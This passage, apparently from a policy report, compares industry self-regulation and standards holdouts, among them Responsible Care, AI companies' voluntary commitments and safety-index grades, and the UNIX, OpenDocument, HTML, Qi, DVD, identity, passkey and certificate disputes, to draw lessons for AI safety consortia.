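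After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. This could be because of the sort of firm that joins rather than the programme itself, so King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time. The effect was then no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left during the study, so this comparison relied on little data. King and Lenox concluded that the programme probably hadn't helped, and were more cautious about whether it had done harm.

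Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the non-members began cutting their emissions faster, while the members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox tentatively suggest that Responsible Care drew the attention of campaigners and investors to the firms outside it. If so, the programme changed the conduct of outsiders more than that of its own members. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, or may already have made the cheapest cuts.

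Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. A firm joins Responsible Care on behalf of all its plants. If strict local regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, joining costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The New Jersey regulators have no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana, so if the programme works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than a similar plant whose owner had no such reason to join. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument. The study used several others, including whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

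An early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that members did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to similar non-members. In several versions of the calculation, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher. The average plant cut this figure by 6% a year, so joining offset roughly a year of reductions. With a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the estimated increase in toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9%. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither sample showed an average benefit.

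In the raw figures, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6% for non-members, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger. This advantage disappeared when members' plants were compared with similar non-member plants, probably in part because dirtier firms have more cheap ways to cut pollution.

The method may be flawed because it assumes that events at one plant don't affect pollution at the same firm's other plants. The programme would look better than it was if Dow learned a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, and worse than it was if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested the assumption statistically, but such tests can miss a problem that affects all the instruments in the same way.

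Responsible Care began requiring outside certification in 2002. King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001, so neither study can show whether certification helped. The case for it comes from comparing different programmes, which is weaker evidence than a before-and-after study. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The nuclear power industry's programme, which King and Lenox cite as a success, also had fewer companies, less competition between them and a regulator that could shut down a plant, any of which might have mattered more than inspections.

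### How AI companies score against their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

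Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

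Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%, the average can't be above 21%.) Scores averaged 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of the companies didn't make models that produce either, and many got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

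The results on information sharing show that companies can join a consortium without sharing much through it. All 16 companies earned the point for belonging to a forum where they could share information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven earned the point for belonging to a forum that shared information about risks. Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an arrangement for giving the government non-public information.

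Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average score of 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Part of this difference is circular, because Forum membership itself earned points for information sharing. But that whole commitment is worth only 13 points out of 100, so it probably explains less than half of the gap.

A bigger problem is that the Forum's members differ from the other signatories in many ways. All six signed the commitments in the first round, and they include the largest developers of general-purpose models, for which the White House mainly wrote the text. Some of the other signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applies to them. Inflection, the only first-round signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, which suggests that signing early did not by itself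 produce a high score, though one company is weak evidence.

The scores also measure what companies disclose. A company with excellent security would get zero if it published nothing about it on its website. The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the full team settled the rest.

Because the study covers only signatories, it can't show whether signing made a difference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison with non-signatories. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked a panel of experts to grade nine leading AI companies for the July 2026 edition. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No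 Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The following table gives the spread of grades in six areas. The averages come from converting the letters into the index's own points.

| Area | Best grade | Middle grade | Companies with an F | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | D | 0 | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B− | C− | 2 | 1.3 |
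| Safety frameworks | B− | D | 2 | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D− | 4 | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | D− | 4 | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | 6 | 0.4 |

Companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which concerns the most extreme risks. This is perhaps unsurprising, since publishing a document is much easier than showing that they could control a system more capable than any that exists.

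The top four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all signed the White House commitments (Google signed for DeepMind), and none of the three that failed had signed them. So signatories score better, but the two groups differ in other ways. For instance, DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French, and the commitments mainly concerned American companies.

Changes in the companies' rankings over time don't follow membership. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had been a signatory since 2023 and xAI had never been one, so something else must have moved their scores. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that both were among the companies with the worst grades in the previous edition.

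High-ranking companies have also changed what they promise. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If a score compares a company's conduct with its own promises, the company can improve its score by promising less.

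An outside benchmark avoids that difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to score twelve developers' policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. Many of the criteria are adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance, so a company that deletes a promise should lose points. But the scores cover only the text of each policy. A company could score well and then ignore its policy, just as a chemical firm could adopt all six codes and go on polluting.

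### Membership as a measure of conduct

In the chemical industry, members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began. Among the AI companies that signed the White House commitments, Forum members had the best records on paper. Members can therefore have either good or bad conduct, depending on why firms join. A company with a strong safety team may join because it would have to change little to follow the rules, while one with a poor record may join because it needs protection from criticism.

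Having large firms as members does not guarantee results either. Responsible Care's members made most of the industry's output by volume and included many of its best-known names, a breadth of membership that many AI consortia lack. The programme still produced no measurable improvement among them. Recruiting the missing frontier developers would give an AI standard much wider coverage, but this would not improve safety if the standard had no effect on the firms that joined.

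Researchers could discover this about Responsible Care only because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable long-running data on incidents, security failures or skipped tests that covers both members and non-members. Without such data, researchers may be unable to tell whether a consortium's members have become safer or merely publish more.

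## Case histories of product formats and software standards

The chemical industry's emissions data record only what companies did. Old disputes over computer and electronics formats left a better record of why firms stayed outside a group and what later changed their minds, because the companies argued with one another in press releases and newspaper advertisements. In each of five well-known cases, firms with market power stayed outside the body writing a compatibility standard or refused to follow its plan. The disputes lasted from a few months to 15 years.

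### UNIX, 1988 to 1994

UNIX is an operating system that began at AT&T's Bell Labs in 1969. AT&T licensed it to many computer makers, each of which altered it, so by the mid-1980s a program written for one company's UNIX often wouldn't run on another's. Customers wanted a common version, and the market was worth competing for. *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization* (Saloner, 1988) reports 600,000 UNIX installations at the end of 1987, 256,000 of them less than a year old.

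In late 1987 AT&T agreed to buy a fifth of the workstation maker Sun Microsystems, and the two companies planned to merge their versions of UNIX. This alarmed their competitors. *Two Bits* (Kelty, 2008) explains that a company which owns the leading version of a system hears about every change first, and can alter its own product before its rivals know what the new standard requires. In January 1988 a group of rivals met at the Palo Alto offices of the computer maker DEC and asked AT&T for talks. *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars* (Salus, 2015) recounts that the talks achieved nothing, so the group invited IBM to join. In May seven companies founded the Open Software Foundation (OSF) to produce a UNIX that would eventually need no licence from AT&T.

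Each sponsor promised the OSF $4.5 million a year for three years, and the sponsors held three-quarters of the seats on its board. Ordinary members paid $25,000 a year and could contribute ideas and review specifications. These details come from Saloner, whose research the OSF helped to fund. AT&T discussed joining, but the negotiations collapsed. That October AT&T, Sun and 17 other manufacturers announced a rival group, UNIX International, to promote AT&T's version. Axelrod's model came close to predicting this split.

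Each group ended up with about 200 members, and about ten companies joined both. According to a newspaper report that Kelty quotes, a company might join its opponents' group to avoid seeming hostile to openness or to monitor them.

The result was a fork, with large companies behind each version, and it ended in stages. Sun gave up its own design for windows and menus and adopted the OSF's, called Motif. In September 1993 the main UNIX suppliers and both alliances settled on a common list of interfaces, which they announced in *Industry Leaders Agree on Commons Interface Specification for Unix-Based Operating Systems*. In March 1994, almost six years after the OSF began, former participants in both alliances joined a single organisation. Open Software Foundation's *Leading Vendors Unify to Accelerate Open Systems* (1994) lists the holdouts among the founding companies, Sun through its software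 subsidiary and AT&T through its computer division.

One explanation is that both sides now had a common competitor. Gordon Bell wrote in *Prospects for Unix in a Standards World* in February 1995 that fear of Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for servers and workstations, had pushed the UNIX companies back towards a standard. Bell joined Microsoft later that year, but the title of the South China Morning Post's *Fear of new foe prompts UNIX peace* suggests that others had the same impression at the time. The original grievance was also disappearing. AT&T sold its stake in Sun in the early 1990s, and in 1993 it sold UNIX to the software company Novell. In terms of Simcoe and Watson's model, the private benefit of holding out had shrunk just as the benefit of a common standard grew. Because the two changes came so close together, we can't tell from the history which mattered more.

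The UNIX vendors made peace too late to stop Microsoft. Microsoft (1999), citing the research firm IDC, reported 1.56 million new licences for Windows NT Server in 1998, twice the number for all versions of UNIX combined. Licence counts make a cheap product look more successful than revenue does. In 1996, the first year in which NT outsold UNIX on servers, revenue from small UNIX servers still grew by 22% and from mid-sized ones by 34%.

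The fork also doesn't fully explain Microsoft's success, which Kelty attributes largely to the company's brand, the huge number of PCs already running its software, and the programmers who depended on them. A united UNIX would have faced the same advantages.

Neither alliance expected Windows to follow its rules, so Microsoft was not a holdout from either. It did comply, in a narrow sense, with a related formal standard for UNIX-like interfaces, called POSIX. The US government could require the operating systems it bought to support POSIX, so Microsoft included a basic POSIX component in Windows NT. The component satisfied the purchasing rule without changing the rest of the product, but few programs used it.

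### Office documents, 2005 to 2008

In the early 2000s most offices saved their documents in formats that Microsoft controlled. Sun owned a competing set of programs, StarOffice, and wanted a public format that any company's software could read and write. In December 2002 OASIS, a software standards consortium, set up a committee to write one. *Massachusetts and OpenDocument* (Updegrove, 2005) reports that the committee's first members included Boeing, Corel, Sony, Australia's national archive and the Society of Biblical Literature, and that IBM joined later.

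Sun also invited Microsoft. According to Tech Monitor, a product manager for Microsoft Office replied that the company had no interest in another file format that pandered to the lowest common denominator. ADTmag's *Open XML versus ODF* (2006) pointed out that Microsoft had long belonged to OASIS but stayed off this committee. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer whose clients included OASIS, argues that a dominant company may stay out because it can lose more from a successful common standard than any royalties would repay. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the leading firm refuses compatibility for the same reason.

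OASIS approved the OpenDocument format in May 2005. Four months later, Massachusetts announced that from January 1, 2007, its executive agencies would have to save new office documents in either OpenDocument or Adobe's PDF. Employees could keep using Microsoft Office if they converted their files. Microsoft had already said that Office would not support OpenDocument, whatever the state decided. Directions on Microsoft (2005) judged that losing Massachusetts as a customer would barely affect Microsoft's finances, but that similar rules elsewhere could force customers and partners to adopt alternatives to Office.

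The state had not prepared well. Its officials tested the recommended software only after issuing the rule, and by June 2006 they had found that it didn't meet the needs of disabled employees, according to *Report on the Examination of the Information Technology Division's Policy* (2007), which the Massachusetts state auditor published. Organisations representing blind people had raised this problem before the rule took effect. The promised savings of $26 million were also doubtful. The auditor found that $8.5 million of this came from counting the replacement of old computers as a cost of choosing Microsoft, although the state would have had to replace them anyway.

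The state instead decided to keep Microsoft Office and install plug-ins that could save files as OpenDocument, with a new deadline of June 2007. By then, it had installed them on 250 of the 50,000 computers it had targeted, or 0.5%.

Microsoft, meanwhile, said in November 2005 that it would submit its own format to Ecma, the standards association, and promised licensing terms that would remove "virtually all barriers" for outside developers, as *Microsoft Drops the Other Open Format Shoe* reported. Two Microsoft employees chaired the new Ecma committee, with a vice-chair from the British Library, according to *Ecma TC45* (Paoli, Valet-Harper and colleagues, 2005). The committee had to produce a standard fully compatible with the format Microsoft had submitted, so it had little freedom to change the design. Ecma approved the result, Office Open XML, in December 2006, and Massachusetts added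 it to its list of acceptable formats in August 2007.

Microsoft also wanted ISO to approve Office Open XML. *Another Day, Another Episode (or two)* explains that some governments, particularly in Europe, had to use ISO standards, and that OpenDocument became an ISO standard in 2006. Office Open XML failed its first ISO ballot in September 2007, when 53% of the participating countries supported it and 26% of all votes were against, both outside ISO's limits for approval. After changes to the text, it passed in 2008 with 75% in favour and 14% against, and ISO published it that November.

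The result was two ISO standards for the same kind of document. But OpenDocument did affect Microsoft. The company published thousands of pages about a format it had previously kept under tighter control, and in 2009 it added OpenDocument to Office as an option, while keeping its own format as the default. The Massachusetts rule probably helped, since Microsoft turned to Ecma only two months after the state adopted the rule. However, the European Union had already been asking Microsoft to standardise its formats for more than a year, so the change can't be attributed to Massachusetts alone.

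Microsoft avoided OpenDocument, which its competitors had written, because it could offer governments an open standard of its own. Massachusetts had asked for openness to keep public records readable, and once Microsoft's format seemed open enough, the state had little reason to exclude it. If a buyer insists only on "a recognised standard", a dominant supplier can meet the requirement by getting its own practice recognised. The buyer can prevent this by naming one particular standard, but it then needs products that its employees can use.

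### Web pages, 2004 to 2019

In the 2000s the W3C was responsible for the rules of HTML, the language used to write web pages. It planned to replace HTML with XHTML 2, a stricter language incompatible with existing pages. At a workshop in June 2004 two browser makers, Mozilla and Opera, proposed extending HTML instead, but lost a straw poll by 14 votes to 8. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera had founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to write the extension themselves. Their companies held out against the W3C's plan while remaining members of the organisation.

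None of the three was dominant, since Microsoft's Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the browser market in 2004. Microsoft stayed out of the new group, which had no policy to protect members from one another's patents. But Microsoft didn't build XHTML 2 into its browser either, so the W3C was writing a language that no major browser would support.

The W3C gave way slowly. In 2007 it started a new HTML group, which included Microsoft and worked from the WHATWG's draft. Two years later it announced that it would stop work on XHTML 2. The two organisations developed HTML together until they disagreed over how to publish it. The WHATWG wanted a single document that its editors would update continuously, while the W3C wanted finished, numbered versions. The W3C published three of these between 2014 and 2017, and they increasingly differed from the WHATWG's text. In 2017 the WHATWG adopted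 a patent policy and gave control to a steering group of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. In May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing a separate HTML standard, but kept a role in reviewing the WHATWG's.

XHTML 2 is a clear case of irrelevance, because browsers would have worked the same way if nobody had written it. The consortium (W3C) and the outsiders (WHATWG) later published separate versions of HTML, but this was mostly not a fork, because browser makers followed the WHATWG's version. The W3C adopted the WHATWG's standard, whereas outsiders usually adopt the consortium's.

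The browser makers won because an HTML rule has no effect until a browser applies it. Their design was also better for people with existing websites, which fits Nikkhah and colleagues' finding that a new version of a protocol needs to work with what people have already installed. An AI consortium without frontier developers would be in a similar position to the W3C if it wrote a procedure for testing models during training, because only the developer can carry out those tests.

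The settlement ended the confusion, but it gave four browser makers control over a language that everyone on the web uses. Website owners and disabled users can still comment on changes but have no seat on the steering group.

### Wireless charging, 2008 to 2018

A wireless charger works only if it uses the same method of transferring power as the phone lying on it. In December 2008 a group of companies formed the Wireless Power Consortium, which published the Qi standard in 2010. Two competing groups appeared in 2012. Procter & Gamble and a charger company, Powermat, founded the Power Matters Alliance, whose technology went into Starbucks cafés. The Alliance for Wireless Power promoted a different method, which could charge up to eight devices from one transmitter.

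Apple stayed out of all three groups, and its iPhones had no wireless charging. In 2012 its head of marketing, Phil Schiller, questioned whether a charging pad was convenient when the pad had to be plugged into the wall. Apple had less to lose by waiting than the leader in a typical format war. iPhones charged well by cable, so a customer was unlikely to reject one because it couldn't use a café's charging pad.

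While Apple stayed out, three industry groups promoted competing standards for wireless charging. In 2015 Samsung made the split matter less to phone owners by selling a phone that worked with both Qi chargers and those of the Power Matters Alliance. Qi's two newer rivals merged the same year. Even so, Qi kept its lead, and by 2017 manufacturers had built it into more than 200 models of phones, tablets and other devices.

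Apple joined the Wireless Power Consortium in early 2017 and announced its first iPhones with Qi that September. Powermat then promised to make its public chargers work with the new iPhones, and it joined the consortium in January 2018. Apple's move, almost nine years after the consortium's founding, was adoption by the strictest test because its phones now met a requirement that no earlier iPhone had met.

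Apple's adoption of Qi quickly ended the contest between wireless charging standards, since no café chain wanted chargers that didn't work with an iPhone. Apple is usually credited with deciding the contest, but Qi was already ahead and might have won without it, though more slowly. No law forced this choice, though one later made Apple adopt the common phone charger.

In 2020, after joining the consortium, Apple introduced MagSafe, a charger that holds the phone in place with magnets. Phones with MagSafe charged at up to 15 watts on Apple's own charger but at only 7.5 watts on a Qi one, so Apple complied with the common standard while keeping the better performance for itself. The consortium later based part of the next version, Qi2, on Apple's magnetic design, and newer iPhones can also charge at 15 watts or more on Qi2 chargers. A consortium that recruits a dominant firm can end up changing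 its standard at least as much as the firm changes its products.

### DVD, 1995

In early 1995 two groups of companies were preparing incompatible discs for storing films. Sony and Philips led one group, and the other included Toshiba, Matsushita and Time Warner. Computer companies belonged to neither group, but they expected to put the new disc drives in their machines. Alan Bell, a researcher at IBM, learned of both projects and brought together experts from across the computer industry. They wanted to avoid a repeat of the contest between VHS and Betamax videotapes, which had left many people with machines that could no longer play new films.

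On August 14, 1995, Apple, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Microsoft announced they would accept only one format. On September 15, the two camps agreed to merge their designs. The new disc took most of its physical structure from Toshiba's side and its method of encoding data from Philips and Sony. The encoding made the disc more reliable but cut its capacity from 5 gigabytes to 4.7. The first players went on sale in Japan in November 1996.

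All the companies therefore adopted one standard before customers had bought anything. The computer makers had unusual power because they were large buyers acting together, and because neither camp yet had factories full of finished discs to protect. In Simcoe and Watson's model, that kind of past spending makes a deal harder. The computer makers also had no disc format of their own, so neither camp could dismiss their refusal as an attempt to win the contest.

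Film studios were pressing for a merger too, because they didn't want to release every film twice. A month is also very little time to combine two complicated designs, so the announcement may have sped up a deal that was already likely.

The agreement didn't last when the industry moved on to home-recordable discs. In 1997 several companies, including Philips and Sony, formed an alliance to promote a recordable disc that competed with the main DVD group's. The split became harmless after manufacturers built drives that could handle both types. A device that supports two formats works like the adapters in Katz and Shapiro's model, letting customers ignore a disagreement that the companies never settle.

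### The five outcomes compared

The table shows the time from the start of each dispute to the event that largely settled it. For office documents, the time is counted from the standard's approval.

| Case | Outcome | Time taken | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX | Fork, then a shared specification | Almost 6 years | AT&T gave up its stake while Windows NT threatened both sides |
| Office documents | Fork, with OpenDocument as an option in Microsoft Office | 3½ years | Microsoft could get its own format approved |
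| Web pages | Irrelevance of XHTML 2, then adoption of the outsiders' text by the W3C | 15 years | Browser makers chose which rules to apply |
| Wireless charging | Fork, then adoption by Apple | Almost 9 years | Apple chose the format that was already ahead |
| DVD | Adoption before launch, then a fork over recordable discs | Less than 1 year | Large buyers jointly refused to accept two formats |

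Each case's label depends on when the observer assesses it. UNIX in 1992 and wireless charging in 2016 would both have counted as simple forks. The W3C's HTML would have looked healthy in 2014, when the consortium published its first numbered version after years of work.

A holdout's power seems to depend on whether the standard can work without it. Market share alone doesn't explain the results. Microsoft dominated office software and avoided adopting OpenDocument as its main format, but the founders of the WHATWG defeated the W3C's plan with a small share of the browser market. The W3C needed them to build its language into their browsers. The DVD buyers similarly controlled something both camps wanted.

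### What famous fights leave out

These five cases are a poor sample of all standards, because historians have no fight to write about when a firm follows a consortium's specification without comment. Suppose that strong firms stayed outside 100 consortia. In 80 cases they quietly followed the finished standard, in 10 they quietly ignored it, and in 10 there was a public fight, half of which ended in a fork. Someone who studied only the fights would think that half of all cases ended in a fork, when the true figure was 5%.

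Those numbers are invented, and the quiet cases could just as easily be failures. One such failure is on record only because a famous fight followed it. In 1984 a UNIX user group published a standard list of functions that every version should support. According to Kelty, manufacturers immediately ignored it. Any short-term test would count the list as irrelevant, yet formal standards bodies then used it as the basis for POSIX. To estimate how often holdouts adopt standards, a researcher would have to start with a complete list of the standards that consortia had published and trace each one, including those nobody had argued about.

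*Coordination costs and standard setting*, a study of how 56K modems went from a split to a common protocol, argues that the usual model of a standards war gives the wrong picture of this famous case. It focuses instead on the costs of coordination, and on how sales of early modems and negotiations in the International Telecommunication Union affected each other. The "deciding factors" in the table could also mislead, because each is a judgement made after the result was known. For UNIX, there are at least two good candidates for the deciding factor.

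The cases also all concern compatibility, so each holdout had customers who would benefit if it adopted the standard others used. iPhone owners could use more chargers once Apple adopted Qi, and Microsoft could sell Office to governments that wanted OpenDocument once it supported the format. A frontier developer that ignores a safety standard usually faces no such pressure.

A split in AI safety standards may therefore last longer than the splits in these markets did. People with the wrong disc or charger notice at once and complain, which gives companies a reason to build a device that handles both. If two AI companies follow different rules for testing dangerous abilities, their customers may never notice. A developer could also repeat Microsoft's move at Ecma more easily, because a safety standard based on its own practices would not need any other company's products to work with it.

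## Case histories of security and workplace-safety standards

Visitors to a website usually don't notice if its security certificate was poorly checked, and shoppers can't tell whether the factory that made a shirt has working fire exits. Disputes over security and workplace-safety standards therefore resemble the AI case more than disputes over discs and chargers do, although standards for signing in to websites also involve compatibility.

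### Online identity, 2001 to 2009

In 2001 Microsoft wanted people to sign in once, through its Passport service, to use many websites. That March it announced HailStorm, a set of services that would store people's contacts, calendars and other personal information and rely on Passport to identify them. Many companies didn't want Microsoft standing between them and their customers. In September Sun Microsystems and others formed the Liberty Alliance to write an open alternative. The alliance grew to more than 150 organisations, but Microsoft did not join.

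Liberty's design let a bank or employer vouch for a user to any other site that trusted it, with no central account. This arrangement is called federated identity. Microsoft, IBM, VeriSign and several other companies developed a competing specification, WS-Federation. A business that wanted to connect its sign-in system to a partner's could find that the partner had chosen the other specification.

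Microsoft's Passport failed as a login service for the whole web. Microsoft shelved HailStorm about a year after announcing it, after finding few willing partners. In 2002 Microsoft settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misrepresented Passport's privacy and security. eBay stopped accepting Passport in early 2005. The service survives as the Microsoft account, which people use mainly for Microsoft's own products.

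Liberty's specifications had mixed success. OASIS, the consortium behind OpenDocument, merged the sign-in part into the SAML 2.0 standard in 2005, and many employers came to use it for workplace software. Liberty's more ambitious specifications, for sharing personal data between services, found few users besides France Telecom and a French government website. Microsoft and Sun published a way to connect their two systems in May 2005, and Microsoft later built SAML 2.0 into its server software. OASIS also approved WS-Federation, which left two competing standards, and Microsoft, the holdout, ended up supporting both.

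Corporate customers probably decided the matter, because many ran software from both camps and wanted it to work together. A 2004 legal settlement between Microsoft and Sun, which included a promise of technical cooperation, also helped. Microsoft shelved HailStorm before Liberty had published any specifications, so they can't explain HailStorm's failure. The alliance's membership list may have mattered more, because Microsoft could see from it how many potential partners would refuse.

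Neither side won the consumer market. Many websites now use newer standards to let people sign in through Google, which is close to what Passport's opponents feared.

### Passkeys, 2012 to 2026

The FIDO (Fast IDentity Online) Alliance formed in July 2012 to replace passwords. Google joined its board the following April (Engadget, *Google joins the FIDO Alliance, supports its two-factor authentication standard*, 2013). Microsoft followed in December, when Apple and Samsung were still not members (Engadget, *Microsoft joins the FIDO Alliance to put an end to passwords*, 2013).

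Under FIDO's standards, a user's device creates a pair of linked keys for each website. The site stores the public key, and the device uses the private key to sign a new challenge at each login. The device will sign only for the site's real address, so a convincing copy of a bank's website can't obtain a signature that works on the real one.

Progress was slow even with Google and Microsoft on the FIDO Alliance's board. In 2016 there were just over 100 certified products and few deployments, according to Shamas (2026), the alliance's head of marketing. Most major browsers supported the technology by the end of the decade. Apple added support for FIDO security keys to Safari in 2019, so it was partly complying before it joined the alliance. It took a board seat in February 2020 (The Next Web, *Apple joins FIDO alliance to support password-free authentication*, 2020).

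Two years later, most consumers still used passwords. FIDO Alliance's *How FIDO Addresses a Full Range of Use Cases* (2022) acknowledges that the technology had not reached large-scale consumer use, and attributes this to the way devices stored the keys. People who lost a phone also lost the keys on it. The alternative was to buy a separate security key and carry it everywhere, which few people wanted to do.

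The remedy was to copy the keys between a person's devices through an online account. The FIDO Alliance needed operating-system makers to change their products, but it didn't need to change its standards, which had never forbidden this. Apple had demonstrated synced keys in 2021 under the name "passkeys", and in May 2022 it announced jointly with Google and Microsoft that all three would support them over the coming year (Apple, 2022).

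FIDO estimated that people were using about 3 billion passkeys in 2025, as Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025) reported, and 5 billion in May 2026. These are the alliance's own figures, based partly on unpublished data. It also commissioned a survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, published in FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026). Three-quarters had enabled a passkey on at least one account, and 49% used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. (Shamas calls this "nearly half the world's population", but the survey covered only people who regularly log in to online services.)

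Passwords remain common. In a parallel survey of 1,400 decision-makers at larger organisations, 68% said their organisation had deployed passkeys for staff or was deploying or testing them. Only 30% said employees mainly signed in with passkeys, while 57% named a method that a fake website could defeat. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026), an independent census of 100,000 websites, found that popular sites were much more likely to offer passkeys. Most sites that offered them also kept passwords, so an attacker could still get in with a stolen password.

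Apple's membership alone did not produce this growth, since little changed for consumers in the two years after it joined. By 2022 Google had been a member for nine years and Microsoft for more than eight. The decisive step was a product change that only operating-system makers could make. All three companies acted together, so Apple's contribution cannot be separated from the others'.

Switching to passkeys also made the companies' products more convenient. Expert Insights cites a FIDO finding that passkeys cut login time by 73%. A frontier AI developer that joined a safety consortium would usually lack that incentive to take the costly next step.

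### Website certificates, 2017 to 2026

A website certificate is a small file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities, or issuers, check that the applicant controls the web address and then sign the certificate. Issuers and browser makers together write the rules for certificates in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary consortium founded in 2005. A proposal passes only with two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers and a few other software companies, counted together.

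Browser makers and certificate issuers disagreed for years over how long a website's certificate should last. If someone sells a web address, the old certificate keeps working until it expires, and the seller could use it to impersonate the new owner. Long lifetimes also delay repairs to the certificate system. In 2019 a certificate could last 825 days and rely on an identity check that was already 825 days old, so a mistake could persist for four and a half years.

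In 2019, Google proposed limiting the lifetime of website certificates to 398 days. All seven browser makers voted in favour, but the certificate issuers defeated the proposal (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). Entrust, one of the issuers opposed, argued that nobody had produced a comprehensive security analysis and that the change would make more work for website owners (Bailey, *Ballot SC22*, 2019). In a poll by DigiCert, another issuer, 81% of the customers who responded opposed the change, and 70% had no software to replace certificates automatically.

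Apple then imposed the limit alone, telling a Forum meeting in February 2020 that its products would reject any certificate issued from September 1 with a lifetime above 398 days. Both Apple and the issuers that refused the rule belonged to the Forum, so this was not a case of companies staying out of the group.

The issuers' votes couldn't protect them because each browser or operating system comes with its own list of trusted issuers. When someone opens a website, the browser checks that the certificate traces back to a company on the list and meets any other conditions the browser maker has set. If it doesn't, the visitor sees a warning or no page at all. Issuers could have kept selling two-year certificates that worked in other browsers, but hardly any website owner would buy one that didn't work on iPhones, so one large browser maker's limit applied to nearly the whole web.

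Apple could also punish an issuer directly. Entrust (2020) warned that Apple might remove an offending issuer from its trusted list, which would make all of that company's certificates useless on Apple devices. This power makes Apple a gatekeeper, a firm that controls access to something others need and can make compliance a condition of access. Google used similar power in 2024, when it announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust itself after a series of compliance failures.

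Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson wanted shorter certificate lifetimes but would have preferred an agreement in the Forum, she wrote in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Wilson, 2020), a discussion that began with Apple's announcement. She added that the change was already under way. Mozilla then asked every issuer on its list about the new limit. According to Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020), all of them planned to comply by September, and Mozilla intended to adopt the rule whatever the Forum decided.

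The CA/Browser Forum approved the limit in July 2020, as part of a package of rules that individual browser makers had already introduced. Its *Ballot SC031* (2020) explains that issuers in practice had to satisfy "the union of the most-restrictive policies". Seven issuers that had voted against the limit in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, supported the package, and eight other opponents didn't vote.

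| Year | Proposed maximum lifetime | Issuers (yes–no) | Browser makers (yes–no) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 398 days | Only one in favour | 2–2 | Failed |
| 2019 | 398 days | 11–20 | 7–0 | Failed |
| 2020 | 398 days, already Apple's rule | 15–4 | 5–0 | Passed |
| 2025 | 47 days, in stages | 25–0 | 4–0 | Passed |

In 2017, Microsoft voted no and Apple abstained (Helme, *Ballot SC22*). The result shows that control of the list gives browser makers little influence as a group if they disagree.

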